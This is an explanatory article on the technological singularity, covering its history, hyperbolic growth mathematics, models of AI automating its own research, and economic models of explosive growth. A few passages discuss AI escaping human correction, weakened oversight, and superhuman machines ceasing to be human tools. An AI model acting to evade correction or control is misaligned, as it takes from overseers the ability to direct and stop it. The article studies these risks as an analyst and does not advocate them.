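# Threats to humanity from the technological singularity and their relation to economic transformation

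## What is the technological singularity, and why do economists discuss it?

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which technological change is too fast and too deep for people to foresee or direct. Most writers who expect one think that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, because an AI good enough at research could help to design a better AI, which could do the same. The idea began among mathematicians and spread through science fiction. Economists discuss it because, in their theories, the pace of growth depends partly on human labour and human ideas, and a machine that supplied both would remove an old limit. Some of economists' equations for long-run growth also contain a singularity in the mathematical sense, meaning a date at which the curve rises to infinity.

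Nobody has seen a technological singularity, so the subject consists of forecasts, analogies and models. The people who shaped the subject expected rather different things.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on game theory and early computers and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology and ways of life changing ever faster. This acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the idea in a single sentence, with no date, mechanism or mention of intelligent machines. He also gives some grounds for caution about von Neumann as a forecaster. Von Neumann guessed the political events before the Second World War amazingly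 well, but almost as soon as the war ended, he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess about the method has proved more accurate. He suggested a very large artificial neural network, good with language, that learns through positive and negative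 reinforcement.

Good also estimated what an ultraintelligent machine might be worth. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes (£100 million) in funding, and thought even that would be hard to raise before the machine existed. Although the units were a joke, Good wrote that the questions seemed to him "very real and urgent".

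Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the singularity a subject in its own right. By his own account in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". He compared this transition to the centre of a black hole.

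A decade later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030. He predicted that superhuman minds would then create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, and that the human era would end.

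Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking only of ordinary progress. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, that progress would produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that a superhuman machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

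Much of Vinge's essay is about economics. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work and technological unemployment finally arrived. He also argued that laws against building such machines would fail, because the economic and military advantage of each advance is so great that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is the weakest step in the essay, because it explains why a country would hesitate to stop alone but does not show that countries could never agree to stop together.

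Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop he describes, one minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which could make the brain ten billion times more powerful than the machines. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware would stop improving once its design became too complex to automate. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

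The best-known version is more gradual and much more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and people to merge with them through tiny robots in the body and brain. He predicted the singularity for 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his definition of the singularity as a "future period" of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

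Kurzweil bases his case on his "law of accelerating returns". He estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. His case therefore depends on whether the doubling is real and whether it lasts. The exact date he gives for the singularity has less support. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that a billionfold lead over human intelligence is an arbitrary place to put the event, since the changes Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would already be profound and disruptive. Some of his nearer forecasts also look too early. He expected table-top devices in the 2020s that could make almost any object from cheap raw materials, and no such device exists.

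### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth never produces a singularity in the mathematical sense, because a quantity that grows exponentially is still finite at any given time. People often use "exponential" more loosely, for anything that grows alarmingly fast.

Let x be a quantity that grows over time t, such as knowledge or economic output, and let it start at 1. Suppose first that x grows at a rate equal to its own size, so that dx/dt = x. The solution is x = eᵗ, where e is about 2.718. x doubles every 0.69 units of time, so it eventually becomes enormous, but it is still finite at any given time.

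Now suppose that x grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that dx/dt = x². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t − 1, and therefore x = 1/(1 − t). At t = 1 the denominator is zero and x is infinite. Mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic, after the shape of the curve. The rise from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit.

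| Time t | Exponential, x = eᵗ | Hyperbolic, x = 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, while hyperbolic growth speeds up in percentage terms as the quantity gets larger. Economists found hyperbolic growth in human history well before the current interest in AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. Kremer's equations produce hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity. An intuitive reading is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas feed more people. Growth models can be used to examine whether AI could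 restart such a loop.

Some growth lies between these two cases. If dx/dt = x log x, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but x remains finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form. Ord quotes him from a 2003 exchange as finding it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". So Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the singularity, did not expect one in the mathematical sense, and a few years of rising growth rates would not prove that one was coming.

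The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev, who models long-run history mathematically, argued in 2007 that no real process reaches infinity. A hyperbolic curve may describe a society well for a long time, but the process changes its character before the date when the curve would become infinite. He therefore treats "singularity" as a synonym for "phase transition", the physicist's term for a change such as water boiling, when it stops getting hotter and turns to steam. The growth rate of world population, for example, rose for most of history and began to fall in the second half of the twentieth century, when families had fewer children.

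Ord reaches much the same view about AI. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, and he points out that physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must break down there and that something unmodelled takes over. He adds that even if growth is hyperbolic for only a short time, it could still carry AI through many orders of magnitude before levelling off. Korotayev's argument therefore rules out the infinity, but not a very large rise before the curve flattens, and it leaves open what society would look like afterwards. It also brings the meaning of "singularity" close to Ulam's, in which human affairs do not end but cannot continue in the form we know.

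### Four terms that are easy to confuse

The technological singularity is the broadest of the four terms in common use, and it concerns people's ability to foresee and direct events. An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, in which AI itself speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. In an economic singularity, economic growth keeps accelerating because machines replace the scarce human input, and in the models this acceleration has no limit. Transformative AI, the most modest idea, is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

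These events could occur separately. AI software might improve a thousandfold in a year while power stations took as long as ever to build and clinical trials as long as ever to run, which would be an intelligence explosion without an economic singularity. Robots with only human-level ability might, on some assumptions, make growth accelerate by building more robots. AI could also transform the economy over fifty years, slowly enough for governments to keep up. Von Neumann's singularity, at least as Ulam reports it, does not require AI.

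These distinctions matter because people often use evidence for one event as evidence for another. AI companies already use AI to do part of their research, which is directly relevant to an intelligence explosion but only indirectly relevant to national income. Similarly, ordinary economic growth does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

### The literature on digital transformation

A separate group of economists and management scholars, who study factories, energy and networks, uses similar language to describe digital transformation, the rebuilding of firms and whole economies around digital technology. In *Economic and Organizational Issues of Restructurization of Enterprises within Digital Transformations*, Melnyk and Dehtyarova (2022), economists at Sumy State University in Ukraine, write that humanity is already going through a "phase transition" to a digital society. They divide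 this transition into three overlapping industrial revolutions.

Industry 3.0 is the move to renewable energy, 3D printing, networked production and a common digital form for information. Industry 4.0 adds cyber-physical systems, which are machines with sensors and software that exchange information and can run a production network without direct human participation. Industry 5.0 is the stage of industrial development in which people adapt to this environment, partly through the merger with machines that Kurzweil describes, combining human thought with AI and the human body with technical devices.

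Melnyk and Dehtyarova call the changes "avalanche-like" and report that from 2017 to 2021 world solar energy production rose by 80 percent, sales of robots by 87 percent and sales of electric cars by 112 percent. This growth is fast, at roughly 16 to 21 percent a year, but a start and an end point cannot show whether it is speeding up, so these figures are no evidence of a singularity. Their cost figures are more informative, since by their own test a technology is revolutionary only once most people can afford it. They estimate that the cost of a computer processor fell ten-thousandfold over 35 years, but warn that old and new machines are hardly comparable.

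They are most concerned about a global environmental crisis that threatens the existence of civilisation. They see the new technologies mainly as a way out of it, through clean energy and the reuse of materials. They do not discuss AI escaping human control. Their most useful idea here is that a transition succeeds only if the material base, the information and the connections between the parts all change together. For example, they write that anyone who puts a more powerful engine into a car must also change the fuel supply and much else. Other writers on digital transformation fear that it will widen the gap between strong and weak states.

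### Three threats and what links them

Institutional lag is the delay between a technical change and the laws, schools, agencies and customs that adapt to it. Kurzweil acknowledged the problem in his 2005 book, in a passage headed "The Unbearable Slowness of Social Institutions". Ord worries that AI which speeds up AI research would push capabilities ahead of safety research, deliberation inside AI companies, and society's ability to understand and respond.

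Three threats to human beings and social order could follow. People could lose the ability to correct, stop or direct the AI systems that shape their lives. Societies, or the whole world, could split into groups whose incomes, powers and beliefs differ so much that they no longer cooperate. Some people could also enhance themselves, biologically or technically, so far beyond the rest that humans are no longer roughly equal. The claim common to all three is that technology develops faster than the institutions people rely on to keep it in check.

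## Could AI speed up its own development enough to cause one?

Technology is most likely to advance faster than institutions can adapt if AI research can speed itself up. Many technologies help to improve themselves. Engineers use computer chips to design better chips, for example, and this has not caused an explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round of improvement adds more research effort than is needed to offset the greater difficulty of the next round. So far AI does not seem to add that much, but it might if it took over the whole research process.

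### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* As AI systems get better at research, they do work that would otherwise require more people, so a company's research staff in effect grows. The larger staff then makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, and the staff grows again. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, focuses on software. A company can use an improved model almost at once, while new chips depend on factories that take years to build. The group shares Ord's worry that society would have too little time to respond, and adds that human oversight of AI could weaken.

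Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, but their automated staff could be much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, but only once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

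Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The second figure is the better guide to how far AI is driving its own development. Writing code is only one step in research, so a company whose AI writes four fifths of its code does not make discoveries five times as fast. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and it is not inevitable that it ever will.

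### When would progress keep accelerating?

Economists describe such loops with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If adding 1 percent more researchers increases discoveries by 0.5 percent, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to find the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. C is AI capabilities, and Ȧ is the amount by which A rises in a given time.

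A higher A affects new progress directly, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. It also affects new progress through AI itself, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which do more research. The strength of this effect through AI is the product of two elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself if

(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of C to A) × (elasticity of Ȧ to C) > 1

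The sum has to exceed one because the growth rate is Ȧ divided by A, which goes up only if a 1 percent rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1 percent. Suppose that the direct effect is 0.3, and that 1 percent better algorithms make models 1 percent more capable, which adds 0.5 percent to new progress. The sum is 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress slows down unless the company adds people or computers. If capable models were twice as useful for research, the sum would be 1.3 and progress would speed up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below one, so AI's own contribution to research would have to make up the difference.

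### Today's loop is probably too weak

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three numbers whose product must exceed one. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the team sets the return at one. The second is the gain in capabilities from more efficient algorithms, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. A model gains about 6.5 points when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, or one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. The third is the rise in research effort for each extra point on the index, which must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, for the product to exceed one.

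Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive. Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues measure this gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

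The fourfold figure is weak evidence. The engineers estimated it themselves, Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 percent a point over the same 16 points. Researchers also disagree about how much faster progress becomes when staff are more productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement far lower, at a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work.

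Other errors could mean the loop is stronger than it looks. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They use threefold a year, but the estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. At tenfold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The best reading of the data is that the loop is still too weak, but the data are poor and this could easily be wrong.

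Uneven units on the capability scale could also distort the comparison. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so one more point may be a small improvement in one place and a large one in another. This matters because the 6.5 probably rests mostly on older models, since data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, while the 9 percent comes from newer ones. Changing the units by the same proportion everywhere would not matter, because the 6.5 and the 15 percent would change by offsetting amounts.

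### What full automation would change

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all of the research. The number of AI researchers would then grow in proportion to the software's efficiency, because a company whose models became twice as efficient could run twice as many of them on the same computers. The outcome would depend on the return to research, which they call r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above one, doubling the effort more than doubles software quality, which more than doubles the number of AI researchers.

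They take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In the underlying equation, r equals λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now, and developers would need only about five weeks to make advances that currently take them a year.

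The 17-month figure is uncertain because it depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and Ord accordingly treats λ as one at most. With λ at one and r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

The value of r matters more. The 90 percent intervals for two of the three fields extend below one, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the apparent software gains may have needed bigger computers. However, most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r.

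Chan and colleagues apply the same inequality as Cunningham and colleagues, but to a different degree of automation, so their results do not contradict each other. On today's figures, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56 percent, while with full automation it would raise effort by 1 percent.

| | AI research today | Fully automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
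| Return to research | 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Extra research effort from 1 percent better software | 0.56 percent | 1 percent |
| Product, which must exceed 1 | 0.56 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

The groups differ on the return to research. If the return is already 1.2 to 1.9, today's product is about 0.7 to 1.1, so the loop may be closer to the threshold than Cunningham and colleagues calculate. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not reached the threshold but think the newest systems are probably approaching it. They use the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time, as a rough guide to timing. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if this continues, by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects that take people several months.

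### Why learning new tasks is not enough

Before full automation, AI would do a growing share of research tasks while people did the rest. Tadepalli models this stage and separates progress in capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do) from progress in efficiency (its research output per unit of computing power on those tasks).

AI development keeps accelerating only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and the long-run speed depends on the slower of the two. If AI learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computers over more tasks. Its total supply of AI labour does not grow, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If AI gets more efficient but learns no new tasks, the work that only people can do limits progress, however many AI researchers do the rest.

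Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed one. At the efficiency estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated combinations of plausible values, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. AI mastering another kind of research is therefore weak evidence of an explosion unless AI is also getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

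The estimate for capability depends on the bold assumption that AI can do every research task below a certain length and none above it. Each doubling of that length then automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. Some short tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run, may be harder than long ones, which would make the 3.45 too high. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

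### The brakes

Diminishing returns affect every field, because researchers find the easy ideas first. An r above one already accounts for them, but the estimates of r come from human research, and AI may run out of ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their returns then fell much faster than those from paying human researchers. They made little progress beyond a few thousand dollars per run.

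Computing power may be a more serious limit, since Chan and colleagues leave it out of their 17-month calculation. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and by one estimate 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for large models in the same proportion. If researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models, computing power limits progress much less. They already extrapolate from small models, but nobody knows how far they can take this.

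The gains from better algorithms may depend on having bigger computers. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on model size contributed 2,700-fold, which leaves about 2.6-fold that is independent of size. A company with a fixed stock of computers might therefore gain far less from new algorithms than the past record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected larger computers, and that with fixed computing power, researchers or an AI would look for a different kind.

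Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that surpasses them. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models attempt problems themselves and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs better, but it suits biology less, because results there come from slow and costly experiments. A shortage of data might therefore confine an explosion to certain fields without preventing it.

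AI may be unable to take over or speed up some tasks, and these "weak links" would limit the output of the whole process. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces the amount needed for only one of them. The total can never fall by more than half. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In theory, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome weak links, but there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

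Long training runs also slow the loop, because each round takes time. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many are complete within four years. But if every round must take some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so growth cannot reach infinity in that period.

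Training runs can now take three months or more, but four rounds of improvement a year that each doubled the quality of the software would still improve it 16-fold annually. Long runs therefore limit the speed of an explosion but do not rule out a very large one. Ord thinks it plausible that the growth rate would climb as AI replaced human researchers, then settle at a high constant level once the rounds could get no shorter. Companies can also improve a finished model in much less time than it takes to train a new one, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly.

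### The sceptics' case

In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. The return to research would have to stay above one through every later doubling, even though the easy ideas are found first. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite this objection in *From AGI to ASI* and, like Korotayev and Ord, expect growth to slow before it reaches a singularity. But they add that nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

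But an intelligence explosion does not need to last that long. On Chan and colleagues' figures, a tenfold acceleration requires about 8.5 doublings of software quality, or a 360-fold improvement. The computing power needed to train a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. The field has therefore achieved a gain of about the required size, though its staff and computing power were growing rapidly. The objection is strong against growth that continues for dozens of doublings but much weaker against a short explosion.

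*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that experiments take time that no amount of intelligence can remove. Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but a test takes the same time for every agent, which limits their advantage. An agent that deliberately picks the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as in software.

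The simulation produces a ceiling because its design does not let a smarter agent invent a quicker test. Luuk's argument is still persuasive for drugs and materials, where trials and chemical reactions cannot be rushed. He concedes that it is weaker in purely digital fields. Because AI research is mostly digital, the argument counts more against an economic singularity than against an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics than in the broad abilities that raise economic output.

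## Would the whole economy then grow explosively?

An intelligence explosion would make software far more capable, but most of the economy also needs energy, materials and people. In economists' models, growth can accelerate without limit once machines do every essential task, because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise people. If even a few essential tasks still need people, output can rise a great deal, but growth eventually slows to about the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Economists disagree mostly about how many such tasks will remain and for how long.

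"Explosive growth" usually means output rising by 20 to 30 percent a year instead of today's 2 to 3 percent. In the review *Искусственный интеллект и проблема сингулярности в экономике* ("Artificial intelligence and the problem of the singularity in economics"), Kapeliushnikov (2025) points out that Britain during the Industrial Revolution, Japan in the 1960s, and China in recent decades all grew by less than 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would double every 2.6 years and rise about 700-fold in 25 years.

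### How growth could stop waiting for people

In an ordinary economy, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines did all the work, this shortage would disappear. Output would be proportional to the number of machines times their productivity, and firms could spend part of it on more machines.

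In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that an economy invests 20 percent of its output, that its capital (machines, buildings and equipment) is worth two and a half years of output, and that 5 percent of this capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 20 ÷ 2.5 − 5 = 3 percent a year. Suppose that machines do all the work and become twice as productive. The same capital then yields twice the output, so capital grows by 11 percent a year. If productivity doubles again, capital grows by 27 percent a year. Machines that improve at a steady pace therefore make the whole economy grow faster and faster.

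Research adds another loop, in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines raise output. Kapeliushnikov uses this loop to distinguish two kinds of economic singularity. In the first, machines take over only the production of goods, and growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. In the second, machines also take over the production of ideas, and output can become infinite at a definite date, as in the hyperbolic case.

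He takes the distinction from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose 2017 paper treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. In their model, people and machines each have a fixed productivity at every task, and the share of tasks that machines do rises at a given pace. They found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that a few hard-to-automate tasks might hold it back. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek survey such models in a paper they revised in 2026. Ruan (2026) writes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that Trammell and Korinek derive the conditions under which extensive automation changes both long-run growth and the labour share.

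The economist William Nordhaus states the condition in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when their relative price changes. Suppose computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. If firms then use over 1 percent more computing per worker, the elasticity is above one, and computing's share of their spending grows. If they increase computing per worker by less than 1 percent, that share shrinks.

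Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth exceeded 200 percent a year after about 70 years. With an elasticity below one, the same technical progress would eventually make almost no difference, because the shortage of workers would limit output.

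However, an elasticity below one may not be a permanent barrier. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data that train AI to do more tasks. In this model, output becomes infinite in finite time even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, provided that the economy can keep adding capital. Cheap accounting can't make up for a missing electrician, but a machine that can do the electrician's job replaces the electrician completely. As machines learn more jobs, capital as a whole becomes a better substitute for labour. Economists therefore can't determine what will happen after decades of automation from the elasticity they measure today.

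### The weak-link argument

Sceptics reply that weak links could hold back the whole economy, just as they could hold back AI research. Economists call this the O-ring theory, which Michael Kremer developed in 1993 and named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Suppose production consists of ten equally important tasks, and total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. This is ten divided by the sum of 1/y over all the tasks, where y is the output of each. If every task produces 1 unit, total output is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. Now let nine of the tasks become infinitely productive. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, but the tenth task still contributes 1, so total output rises only tenfold, to 10 ÷ 1 = 10.

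This assumes that the workers who did the other nine tasks stop working. If they all move to the tenth task, it has ten times as many workers and produces 10 units. Its term falls to 1/10, and total output rises to 100.

| Share of tasks left to people | Output if effort on each remaining task is unchanged | Output if all workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 |
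| 50 percent | 2 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 100 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 10,000 |
| None | unbounded | unbounded |

Output is finite as long as people still do any fixed share of the tasks, however small. The table also lends some support to the other side, since a hundredfold rise in output would transform the world without being a singularity.

The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half. For any elasticity σ below one, if people still do a share s of the tasks and effort on each of those tasks is unchanged, output is multiplied by (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)). If all the workers move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)), the formula that Tadepalli uses for AI research. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which reduces the tenfold gain to 2.7-fold and the hundredfold gain to 27-fold.

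Jones and Tonetti apply the first formula to the American economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. They then suppose that cognitive work accounts for a third of output and becomes infinitely productive. Output then rises by about 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and more than triples with 0.75. The 19 percent figure is probably too low even under their own assumptions about tasks, because it leaves out what displaced workers would produce elsewhere.

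History gives the argument some support. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by Charles Jones, notes that US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Growth averaged about the same rate over the 150 years that brought electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet.

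One reason is that people spend a smaller share of their income on things that become cheap. Farming, for example, became far more productive and is now a tiny part of rich economies, so a further leap in farm productivity would hardly affect total growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus looked for it in 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share, but this slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect would matter much more if AI made some things nearly free and left others as expensive as before.

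Weak links may also make AI more dangerous. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when production depends on every link, damaging one can be very costly. AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it raised incomes much.

### How fast do the weak links disappear?

The table uses fixed shares, but automation keeps reducing the share left to people. If that share halved every ten years and all workers moved, output would quadruple each decade, growing about 15 percent a year. Very fast growth could last for decades even if the last task were never automated.

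Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67 percent of tasks in the US economy in 1950 and 19 percent in 2023. At that pace, the share halves about every 40 years. They simulate an economy in which automation leads to more ideas, and ideas to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a later version of the simulation, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest case.

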